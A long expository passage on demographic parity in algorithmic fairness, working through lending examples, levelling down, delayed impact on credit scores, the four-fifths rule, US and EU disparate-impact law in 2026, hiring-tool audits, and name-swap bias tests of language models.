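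One reply is that an organisation seeking profit has no reason to choose badly. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, prove that if a bank's expected profit rises with an applicant's score, the most profitable way to satisfy demographic parity is to lend to the top scorers in each group. Suppose a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns. Lending to the 50 best applicants in B then loses the bank what it would earn on 20 repaid loans, while lending to 50 chosen at random loses what it would earn on 160. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) argues similarly that if a method for making predictions about students gives up as little accuracy as possible for each step towards parity, students with the same rank within their gender group receive consistent predictions.

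This answers the objection for a profit-seeking bank with good scores, but not for someone who wants a group to fail. *Machine learning fairness notions* warns that parity is particularly easy to game in this way. The answer also fails if the scores for B are close to noise, because the top scorers are then nearly random even if the bank does its best.

Repayment records are only a partial check on how well the bank chose borrowers. If 40% of borrowers in B repay, the bank may have chosen badly, or it may have chosen well from a group with few good applicants. Even the better policy in the table produces a lower repayment rate in B than in A.

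### Treating similar people alike

Dwork and colleagues proposed judging fairness between individuals instead. Their method assumes that someone, perhaps a regulator, has defined a distance between each pair of people. The distance is near 0 if the two are alike for the purpose of the decision and near 1 if they are very different. The chances that two people get a loan may then differ by no more than the distance between them.

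For the bank, suppose the distance between two people is 0 if both would repay or neither would, and 1 otherwise. All repayers must then have the same chance of a loan, and so must all non-repayers, which implies equalized odds. The gap can therefore be as large as the perfect predictor's 0.20, and it is zero only if the bank gives everyone the same chance regardless of creditworthiness.

Dwork and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When no distance exceeds 1, the largest gap their condition allows is the earthmover (or Wasserstein) distance between the two groups. If the groups are alike, treating similar people similarly is enough to bring the selection rates together. If the groups are very different, an organisation that insists on both similar treatment and equal selection rates may have to select people almost at random.

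The bank's better policy also fails this test, because a creditworthy applicant has an 83% chance of a loan in A and a 100% chance in B. Yet Dwork and colleagues do not rule out parity. Their method for what they call fair affirmative action requires parity between the groups and similar treatment for similar people within each group, which protects against choosing the wrong members of B. The method relaxes the similar-treatment requirement only for comparisons between the groups, and keeps departures from it small.

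They relax it because the distance may not reflect potential that people in B, having fewer resources, never developed. If so, the strongest applicants in B are more similar to the strongest in A than their records suggest, and equal selection rates no longer conflict with treating similar people similarly.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* argues that liberal political philosophy calls for equal treatment, whereas demographic parity measures equal outcomes. A bank could produce equal outcomes while treating two groups very differently, for example by judging applicants in A on their credit history and those in B by lottery. As an alternative, the paper proposes using an inspector model to try to identify applicants' groups from how the model being assessed treats them.

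### Levelling down

Suppose a bank has a perfect predictor and would normally make 60 loans in group A and 40 in group B. If it can make only 100 loans, it has to make one fewer in A for each one it adds in B. If it has enough money for everyone, it can close the gap in selection rates by making fewer loans in A without making any more in B.

| Loans in each group | Who loses a loan | Who gains a loan | Cost to the bank, in repaid loans |
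|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 people in A who would repay | Nobody | 20 |
| 60 | Nobody | 20 people in B who would default | 120 |

Both options have a gap of zero and 20 mistaken decisions. But if a default costs the bank six times what a repaid loan earns, the bank will choose the first option.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term "levelling down" for closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. They say it happens because parity requires equal selection rates without specifying the rate, and developers usually choose whichever rate gives the most accurate model. The most accurate way to close the gap is to change the least certain decisions, which means rejecting some people in the better-off group who would have been accepted, as well as accepting some in the other group who would have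 been rejected.

In tests of example code from the two main toolkits, closing the gap raised the selection rate for women and lowered it for men. One test trained a decision tree on Adult with Fairlearn, and the other applied AI Fairness 360's reweighing to German Credit. Papers that report only the difference between the rates do not show these changes. The COMPAS experiment by Lei and colleagues is a starker case. There, the gap closed almost entirely because one group's rate of favourable predictions fell.

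A fall in men's selection rate is not enough to show levelling down, since women's gains might have required it. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore compared three ways of treating men and women in Adult:

| Method | Women's selection rate | Men's selection rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard demographic parity | Rises | Falls | Closed |
| Full levelling up | Rises to the men's original rate | Unchanged | Closed |
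| Partial levelling up | Rises as far as under standard parity | Unchanged | Reduced |

Partial levelling up gives women the same selection rate as standard parity, leaves men no worse off, and is more accurate. The men's losses under standard parity therefore did not benefit women. But ranking the three methods by their demographic parity gap would put partial levelling up last.

Levelling up works by setting a minimum selection rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. As the researchers raised the minimum on the Adult dataset, women's selection rate rose until it matched men's, and then both rose together. Closing the gap this way usually reduces accuracy more than requiring equal rates does. The researchers show these results on the training data because the test data were noisier.

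Levelling down is a weakness of most measures that compare groups, not just demographic parity. Mittelstadt and colleagues also found it when using Fairlearn with equal opportunity. A hospital screening for cancer could equalise its detection rates across groups by missing more cancers in the group it serves best, which would be much worse than refusing some loans.

Some people would defend levelling down. A strict egalitarian, who thinks inequality is bad in itself, would see at least one improvement if a city ended unequal access to public housing by abolishing the housing. Few philosophers hold that equality is all that matters. A more practical defence is that levelling down can serve another goal. When Benton County, Oregon, faced a lawsuit to stop it from marrying same-sex couples, it suspended all marriage licences until the courts settled the question, and many gay and lesbian residents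 understood this as support. Similarly, a college that cannot afford to fund every sport as generously as men's football has to cut football to treat women fairly.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept such reasons in principle but find that developers of fairness methods rarely give any. The college's reason applies to a bank with only 100 loans, because each loan that A loses goes to someone in B, but it does not apply to the bank that can lend to everyone.

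### Differences that cancel within groups

Equal selection rates for two groups can conceal large differences among their members. Suppose half of the applicants in each group are women, and the bank makes its 100 loans as follows:

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Group B | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Both groups | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

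A bank can lend to 80% of the women in group B and only 20% of the women in group A even when the demographic parity gap is zero between the two groups and between men and women. Pooling applicants for different jobs can hide differences in hiring data in the same way.

Dwork and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this. An advertiser could show an advertisement to equal shares of two groups, but choose people in one group who are likely to want the product and people in the other who are not. Nearly all the responses would then come from the first group.

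One reply is to compare the smaller groups as well. Treating the four combinations of group and sex as separate groups gives a gap of 0.60 between the highest and lowest rates. On this comparison, the bank's decisions violate demographic parity, and the fault lies with whoever chose the original groups. But ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, many of them too small to give reliable rates. The advertiser's groups are even harder to find, because interest in the product is not a sensitive attribute and an auditor may have no record of it.

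### Loans that fail

Raising the selection rate in B helps the people in B only if getting a loan is good for them. A borrower who defaults gets a worse credit score and may find it harder to borrow next time. Liu and colleagues studied when demographic parity raises or lowers a disadvantaged group's average credit score.

In their model, a borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default, while on average refusal changes nothing. They assume that the bank needs a higher chance of repayment than the borrower does to come out ahead, since a default costs the bank the whole loan but repayment earns it only the interest. Suppose repayment adds 50 points to a borrower's score and default takes away 100. A borrower with a probability p of repaying can then expect a change of:

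50p − 100(1 − p) = 150p − 100

A borrower gains on average from a loan if p, the probability of repayment, is above 2/3. A bank that loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan profits on average only if p is above 6/7. If it maximises profit, it refuses applicants between those two points, even though they would gain on average from a loan.

Suppose that, among 100 applicants in B, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have an 80% chance, 20 have a 60% chance, and 40 have a 30% chance. The bank lends first to the applicants most likely to repay.

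| Selection rate in B | Average change in B's scores | Compared with the profit-maximising policy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (maximum profit) | +7 | – |
| 40% | +11 | Better |
| 60% | +9 | Better |
| 70% | +3.5 | Worse, though scores still rise |
| 80% | −2 | Worse, and scores fall |

Demographic parity could lead to any of these rates. Liu and colleagues prove that it helps the disadvantaged group if that group makes up a suitable share of the population, because parity then raises its selection rate without raising it too far. Parity lowers the group's average score if lending to it at the rate that suits the other group would be harmful and the group is a small enough part of the population. The group's size matters because the common rate is closer to the larger group's rate. If B is tiny and the bank would lend to just over 80% of A, parity raises B's rate to about 80%.

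Equal opportunity does not reliably avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues found cases where equal opportunity helps the disadvantaged group and parity harms it, and cases where the reverse is true. Equal opportunity can lead the bank to make fewer loans in B than it would if it maximised only profit. Parity never does this when the profit-maximising bank would lend to a smaller share of B than of A.

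The case for parity is stronger if the bank scores people in B too low, because it then lends to too few of them and can raise the selection rate further before the loans do harm. Liu and colleagues also suggest the more direct approach of choosing the policy that raises B's average score the most, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, this means lending to 40% of B if the limit allows it. This approach requires a good forecast of how loans affect people, as does any claim that parity will help them.

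Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* when a fairer policy also becomes better for the bank. They compare policies that give different weight to fairness, and judge each by the population that results once people's scores have changed. Lending to an applicant just below the bank's break-even point costs the bank almost nothing in the first round. If the applicant repays, the bank gets a more reliable customer in the second.

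They prove that a bank can improve on a policy that ignores fairness if lending to such applicants in the disadvantaged group costs it less, on average, than refusing them. Some fairer policy is then at least as good for both the bank and fairness, and better for one of them. This condition is enough by itself if the bank aims to reduce refusals in the worst-off group, because doing so never lowers any group's selection rate.

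Because the bank may also close the gap by refusing people in the better-off group, demographic parity needs two further conditions: the bank's gain in B must outweigh its loss in A, and B must not overtake A. This levelling down therefore weakens both the long-term and the moral case for parity. Using US credit scores for Black and white borrowers, Valdrighi and colleagues found that policies with little or no weight on fairness did worse after deployment when the bank counted only the costs of the loans it made.

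A policy that is good for the bank may be bad for its borrowers. If the bank tries to minimize mistaken decisions, including refusals of people who would repay, it can gain from defaults, because an applicant whose credit score fell 100 points after a default is easier to classify correctly than a borderline one. Equal opportunity has a similar flaw. If refusals damage people's prospects more than defaults do, some of the people the bank refuses stop being creditworthy and no longer count as wrongly refused.

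These results all come from simplified models in which a score sums up each applicant and the bank can use a different threshold for each group. They show under what conditions parity can help or harm, but whether it helps in a particular market is an empirical question.

### When the records are wrong

Most of the objections so far assume the bank knows who would repay. Suppose 60 people in each group would repay, but past discrimination has left 20 of those in B with records that mark them as bad risks. A model that predicts the records perfectly lends to 60 people in A and 40 in B.

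| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60% | 40% |
| Share of creditworthy people selected, according to the records | 100% | 100% |
| Share of creditworthy people selected, in truth | 100% | 67% |

An auditor who checks equal opportunity against these records finds nothing wrong, because the check uses the discriminatory records as its standard. The demographic parity gap of 0.20 does reveal the problem. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore think demographic parity suits decisions such as hiring and lending when the historical data are likely to reflect prejudice and there is no agreed truth to compare them with. Bargh and colleagues cite its use in a study of the overrepresentation of minorities in the Dutch criminal justice system, where an arrest or conviction may itself reflect unequal treatment.

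Closing the gap does not undo the harm, however. If the bank has 100 loans and makes 50 in each group, it has 10 more to give in B, where 60 people are recorded as bad risks. Unless the bank can tell them apart some other way, only about three of those 10 loans will reach the 20 people with false records, and the other seven will go to people who default. Parity brings the number of loans closer to what it should have been, but the bank needs better records to identify the people who would repay.

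Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) set out the assumptions behind this dispute in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They distinguish the qualities an organisation wants to base a decision on from the evidence it can observe. A university might want students with perseverance, for example, but can only see their answers to a questionnaire about it. One view, which they call "what you see is what you get", holds that the evidence reflects the qualities accurately. Another, "we're all equal", holds that the groups are alike in the qualities themselves, so any large difference in the evidence must come from how people collected it.

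On the first view, an organisation can treat similar people similarly by relying on the evidence, and forcing selection rates to be equal would be unfair. On the second, relying on the evidence discriminates, and parity corrects this. No dataset can settle which view is right, because it doesn't contain the qualities themselves. Outside evidence can still make one view more plausible, such as research showing that a test underrates one group's ability.

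### When the differences are real but unjust

The two groups may really repay at different rates because one has had a worse start in life. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, separate this from faulty measurement. They distinguish the potential people are born with from the abilities they later develop, and use "life's bias" to mean whatever makes groups diverge between the two. In an example they take from the philosopher Reuben Binns, women appear to repay loans less often than men. This could be because lenders let men pay late without recording it, in which case the records are wrong. But the records could also be right, because more women are single parents and find repayment harder, and the difference may still be unjust.

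In both cases people bear a cost for something they did not choose. This suggests that an organisation should enforce demographic parity if and only if the groups started with equal potential and the difference between them now comes from faulty measurement or an unjust life's bias. The word "unjust" matters because not everyone thinks all such differences call for correction. Some philosophers see nothing unjust in the advantage children gain when their parents read to them, even if the habit is more common in some cultures.

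Hertweck and colleagues then argue that even this rule is false, and give a counterexample for each direction. In the first, air pollution from factories causes a severe disorder in unborn children, and discrimination has forced one group to live nearby. A treatment before birth cures the disorder but leaves the child with migraines for life. Doctors have a perfect test for identifying which children need it. The group living near the factories receives more treatment, so the decisions violate parity, and the disparity has a plainly unjust cause. Yet nobody has any reason to want parity enforced here, because that would mean treating a healthy child or leaving a sick one untreated.

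In the second example, a flood hits a city and its suburbs, and rescue drones save the most lives if they go to the crowded city. One group lives mostly in the city by choice, so its members are ten times as likely to be rescued. No injustice produced this difference, but everyone has an equal claim to rescue. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that fairness calls for moving towards equal chances, though perhaps not all the way, since more people would then die. They admit this example is less secure than the first. Someone who thinks only the number of lives matters will reject it.

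The first counterexample is convincing and applies directly to lending. Parity compensates people for an unjust disadvantage only if the decision benefits the additional people it selects. In the credit score example, loans help applicants with at least a two-thirds chance of repaying and harm the rest on average. The injustice behind a low base rate may be a good reason to help people in B, but a poor reason to give them loans they cannot repay. A grant or a smaller loan might help them more. The argument for parity is stronger for a job with training, where someone who starts behind can catch up.

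In some decisions, neither outcome is better for everyone. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) considers AI systems that help decide what care patients would want when they can no longer say. Equalising the rates at which such a system recommends against resuscitation could override real differences in what people want, an effect the paper calls "moral homogenization". Some of those differences may come from mistrust of hospitals, so they may reflect injustice. But a patient who wants resuscitation does not benefit from a recommendation against it, even if that recommendation helps to equalise the rates between two groups.

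### Comparing people in similar circumstances

Conditional statistical parity is a middle position between requiring equal selection rates for everyone and trusting the records completely. It compares selection rates only among people who are alike in respects that could justify a difference. *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends it whenever factors other than group membership are relevant to the decision.

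Suppose the bank offers small and large loans, and approves small ones more readily because they are less risky.

| | Small loans | Large loans | All loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 48 of 60 (80%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Group B | 28 of 40 (70%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The overall gap is 20 percentage points, but people in B are only 10 percentage points less likely to get a loan than people in A who applied for the same type. The rest of the gap arises because more people in B apply for large loans.

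Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013), in *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*, give a formula for splitting the gap in this way. For each type of loan, they take the average of the two groups' approval rates, 0.75 for small loans and 0.25 for large ones, as the rate that a fair bank would have used. The part of the gap that loan type explains is then:

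explained difference = 0.75 × (0.60 − 0.40) + 0.25 × (0.40 − 0.60) = 0.10

The numbers in brackets are the shares of groups A and B that apply for each type of loan. Subtracting the explained part from the overall gap leaves an unexplained difference of 0.10, which they treat as discrimination. The unexplained difference is always a weighted average of the gaps within each type, so it is zero if the bank treats both groups alike for each type.

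*Why fairness cannot be automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) proposes a similar measure for European discrimination cases, called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of the people approved. Across all loans, B accounts for 60% of refusals and 40% of approvals, a disparity of 0.20. Among applicants for small loans the shares are 50% and 37%, and among applicants for large loans they are 63% and 50%. The disparity is 0.13 for each loan type, so the average is also 0.13. This differs from the unexplained difference of 0.10 because it compares the makeup of the refused and approved groups rather than each applicant's chances of approval.

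Both measures assume that loan type is a legitimate reason for treating people differently. If applicants chose freely, it probably is. If the bank's staff steered people in B towards large loans, the bank also caused the explained half of the gap, and the calculation doesn't show this. If people in B ask for larger loans because discrimination left their parents with no savings to pass on, whether loan type is a legitimate reason depends on whether the bank should have to make up for an injustice it did not cause. The numbers are the same in all three cases. The same doubt applies to Kamiran and Calders's ten job applicants, whose gap disappears within each type of job.

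Adding more factors makes the comparison look fairer but can also explain away almost any difference in selection rates. An organisation accused of discrimination has an incentive to propose many factors, especially ones that correlate closely with the sensitive attribute. Each new factor also divides people into smaller sets, until too few remain in each to compare.

The other fairness conditions fit the same pattern. Equalized odds requires equal selection rates among people with the same true outcome, such as loan repayment, so someone who prefers it to demographic parity in effect treats repayment as a legitimate reason for unequal rates. Someone who thinks the repayment records are biased, or the differences they show are unjust, will not accept that reason. Wachter and colleagues would leave such choices to judges, who can weigh the circumstances of each case with the statistics as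 evidence.

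## Employment audits and tests of language models

Outside research, organisations compare selection rates mainly to check their hiring. They usually calculate the ratio of the rates, called the impact ratio, instead of the difference between them. In the United States, a low ratio can lead to an investigation or a lawsuit.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four US agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below four-fifths (80%) of the rate for the most selected group. An employer that hires 60% of male applicants fails the rule if it hires fewer than 48% of female applicants. The four-fifths threshold came from a panel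 that advised California's fair employment agency in the early 1970s. According to the testing consultant Dan Biddle, it was a compromise between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%.

Failing the four-fifths rule gives an agency with limited staff a reason to look more closely and gives the employer a reason to collect evidence that its test predicts job performance, but it does not make the employer liable. The guidelines also allow exceptions in both directions. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio of 0.60 fails the rule, but chance could easily explain the difference. Hiring 2,500 of 5,000 men and 2,250 of 5,000 women gives a passing ratio of 0.90, yet chance would almost never produce a difference that large.

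Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, for much the same reason. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argue that failing the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for losing a case. They object to a metric called "disparate impact" in fairness papers and toolkits, which divides the minority's selection rate by the majority's and treats 0.8 as the limit. The guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, whereas this metric always compares the minority with the majority and so misses disparities that favour the minority. The metric also gives a different result for refusals. Selection rates of 80% and 70% have a ratio of 0.875, but the matching refusal rates of 20% and 30% have a ratio of 0.67.

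Fairlearn's user guide similarly warns that the rule is often misapplied in machine learning, because a guideline for spotting possible discrimination in US hiring cannot show that a model is fair.

### The steps of a disparate-impact case

In law, disparate impact means that a practice which looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company required a diploma and passing test scores for jobs that some employees without them were already doing well. Congress later wrote the claim into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. A case has up to three steps:

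1. The applicant identifies a particular hiring practice and shows that it causes a disparity.
2. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer as well with less disparity, and that the employer refused to adopt it.

Selection rates matter mostly at the first step, which also requires choosing a population for comparison. In an example from Watkins and colleagues, an analyst could compare the share of women among Brooklyn's firefighters with the share among residents of Brooklyn or of the whole city. Some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population.

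The ratio doesn't show whether a test is related to the job, which is the second step. A lifting test that women pass at half the rate of men may be lawful for hiring firefighters but unlawful for hiring office clerks. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, describes a case from her time as chair of the EEOC. In 2021 the agency won relief for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test. Many of them had already driven trucks successfully, and the company had no evidence that the test related to the job.

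An employer can still be liable for discrimination when its overall selection ratio is good. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The employer then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of all the white ones. The Supreme Court still allowed the claim by Black candidates who had failed the test, because the test had denied them the chance to compete for promotion.

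The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids using different cutoff scores on employment tests for people of different races or sexes. A US employer that uses such a test therefore cannot close a demographic parity gap by setting separate thresholds, even though this is the most accurate way to close it when the scores are true probabilities.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer there may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

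The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool selects people, the auditor compares selection rates in the usual way. If it gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of everyone in the data and compares the shares of each group above it:

impact ratio = group's share above the median ÷ highest such share in any group

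The audit compares the groups at one threshold, the median score, which may not be the threshold the employer uses. In the eight-person example that illustrated the two versions of the gap, group A had scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and group B had 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The median is 0.55, and two people in each group score above it, so the audit gives a ratio of 1. An employer that interviews everyone who scores at least 0.5 would interview three people from A and two from B, a ratio of 0.67.

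The ratio of two groups' selection rates is often closer to 1 when the cutoff is the median score than when it is higher. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped score distributions of the same width, with averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart. About 55% of one group and 45% of the other score above the overall median, a ratio of 0.82. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, it interviews 12.2% of the first group and 7.8% of the second, a ratio of 0.64.

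The law requires employers to have the ratios calculated and to publish them, but it sets no minimum, so no tool can fail the audit. The ratios leave out age and disability, and the auditor may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, distinguishes between testing a hiring tool and testing the hiring process around it. It cites research in which an advertising platform showed job adverts to men and women unequally, whatever audience the advertiser had chosen. A selection rate is calculated only among applicants, so it cannot show that some people never saw the advert.

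A tool can also predict the wrong thing. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future costs, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A comparison of selection rates might well have flagged this algorithm, but would not have identified the cause of the disparity. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who chose what a tool predicts, and why.

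Many employers have published no audit report. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no report is exempt or breaking the law.

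The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement in December 2025 and found it weak. The responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

### Hiring tools that look fair on average

An audit may also combine applications for different jobs. The Stanford-led study *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines what this can hide. It uses records from pymetrics, a company whose algorithms screen applicants for employers. The data cover December 2018 to December 2022 and include about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

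Applicants to these positions play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in that role from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score, and in the study's analysis a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. The models recommended an average of 58.2% of the applicants for each position. Employers typically reject the rest without further review.

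Bommasani and colleagues first compared selection rates across all positions, as pymetrics's own researchers had done, and no group's ratio fell below four-fifths. They then tested each position separately, including only those where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

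| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate across all positions (white applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Impact ratio across all positions | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Share of those positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

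The 25.9% figure is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to positions with adverse impact, and many of those applications still succeeded. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports it as a share of applicants, but 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position.

Bana explained the pattern to Dunham with a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. Disparities can cancel in this way, but in the study the average seems more often to have combined positions with large disparities and positions with small ones. Only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against white applicants, so few leaned strongly the other way. Grouping positions by occupation hid the disparities almost as well, except in architecture and engineering, where the ratio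 was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. That occupation had no more than ten positions for either group.

The company had tried to prevent these disparities. It aims to remove bias from every model, and outside researchers it funded had inspected seven models and found that each was trained with a constraint against adverse impact. One likely reason for the disparities is that job applicants differed from the people in the training data. Models trained to close the demographic parity gap in one part of Boston had larger gaps in another because the people there also differed from those in the training data.

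The size of the problem is uncertain. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups in the study, so the study probably missed some positions with adverse impact. But the estimates of extra recommendations come from positions chosen for their large measured disparities, and chance inflates some of those disparities. The study also covers only one vendor, which uses games, and résumé screening may work differently.

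The researchers had no measure of who would have done the job well, so they cannot say whether any employer broke the law. An employer might show that its model is job-related and that no less discriminatory alternative exists. The researchers recommend that auditors calculate ratios for each position, as the federal guidelines already do for an employer's jobs. The worked example in New York's guidance appears to merge all the data instead.

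Selection rates also cannot show whether the same people are rejected everywhere. Among people who applied to four of the vendor's positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, about 3% would have received no recommendation. When Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate instead, rejections still clustered on the same people more than chance would predict. They found no such clustering beyond chance in a field experiment with 108 large US companies, which did not all use the same screening vendor.

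At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them, so no one was rejected by every model. But in a simulation where people applied somewhat more widely than they really had, an applicant needed about 25 applications to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Two groups could have identical selection rates at every position even if a few members of each were rejected for all of them.

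### The law in December 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to end their use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Its stated reason is that, under this doctrine, unequal outcomes create a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination. The order changed what agencies enforce, but an executive order cannot amend Title VII.

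In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department told the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race to equalise results. On this view, an employer needs to show only that a test is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. The applicant would have to prove that the test caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling.

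Burrows rejects the opinion's reasoning. She points out that Title VII protects people of every race and forbids only unjustified disparities, so an employer with a job-related test has no need to balance its numbers. She is right about the statute. The department's worry is more plausible for the four-fifths rule alone, because an employer can avoid an investigation by keeping its ratio of selection rates at or above four-fifths, whether or not its test is any good.

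The EEOC plans to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though agencies often miss such dates. The withdrawal would not bind other agencies that use the guidelines. Employers would lose the standard method for showing that a test is job-related, but they would still have to prove that it is if an applicant sued.

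A separate EEOC proposal would end the requirement to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. This may matter more than losing the four-fifths rule, since calculating a selection rate requires knowing who applied. ABC News reported in July (*US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026) that the agency is also trying to end yearly reports on the make-up of large employers' workforces. Those reports count employees, not applicants, so they are a much rougher guide to hiring.

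The Education Department also rescinded its disparate-impact rule for schools in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has abandoned disparate-impact cases too, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue. In the closely watched case *Mobley v. Workday*, a Black job seeker sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from companies that used its software. By Dunham's account, the judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal discrimination law because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves. Bana warns that the employers also still face legal risk.

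Some states have added their own rules. California's regulations on automated hiring, in effect since October 2025, make an employer's anti-bias testing, or lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Neither state sets a specific legal limit on the demographic parity gap.

The European Union's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk and requires their providers to examine training data for possible bias, but it does not prescribe a metric. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 while it completes standards and guidance. The European standards bodies have been drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283. European law on indirect discrimination lets an employer justify a disparity if the practice that causes it pursues a legitimate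 aim by proportionate means, so a ratio alone would not settle a case there either.

### Swapping names in a prompt

Researchers often test language models with a method from field experiments on employers. In one of the largest, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 US companies and varied details such as the name. A researcher can do the same with a language model by giving it a résumé, asking whether to interview the candidate, and repeating the request with a name more common in another group. Over many résumés:

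name-swap gap = share of yes answers with group A's names − share with group B's names

The version of the demographic parity gap that a test measures depends on how the model chooses its answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 therefore answers "yes" 70% of the time, like the bank that approved loans by lottery, and the expected gap is the mean-score gap. If the researcher makes the model always give the more likely of two answers, the test measures the thresholded gap with a threshold of 0.5.

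Both groups have the same résumés in this test, so they are equally qualified by construction. A perfect predictor would therefore have a gap of zero, and the main objection to demographic parity, that it rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ, does not apply.

For the same reason, the test cannot show how the model would treat real applicants. Suppose a model ignores names and rejects only applicants with a career break, which 40% of women and 20% of men have. Swapping names gives a gap of zero, but the real selection rates are 60% for women and 80% for men. Whether that disparity is unfair depends on whether career breaks matter for the job, and the swap test excludes differences in career breaks. A name-swap test is closer to a test of whether the model treats people differently because of their group, while a comparison of real applicants is closer to a test of disparate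 impact.

A name-swap gap can be small even when names often change the decision. If changing the name turns ten rejections into acceptances and ten acceptances into rejections, the gap is zero although 20 decisions changed. Researchers can detect this by also reporting how often the decision changes. Names carry other information too, such as age or social class, so testing several names per group is better than testing one.

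In the 2025 paper *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than similar men, and Black men lower than comparable candidates. At a realistic cutoff, these differences would change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

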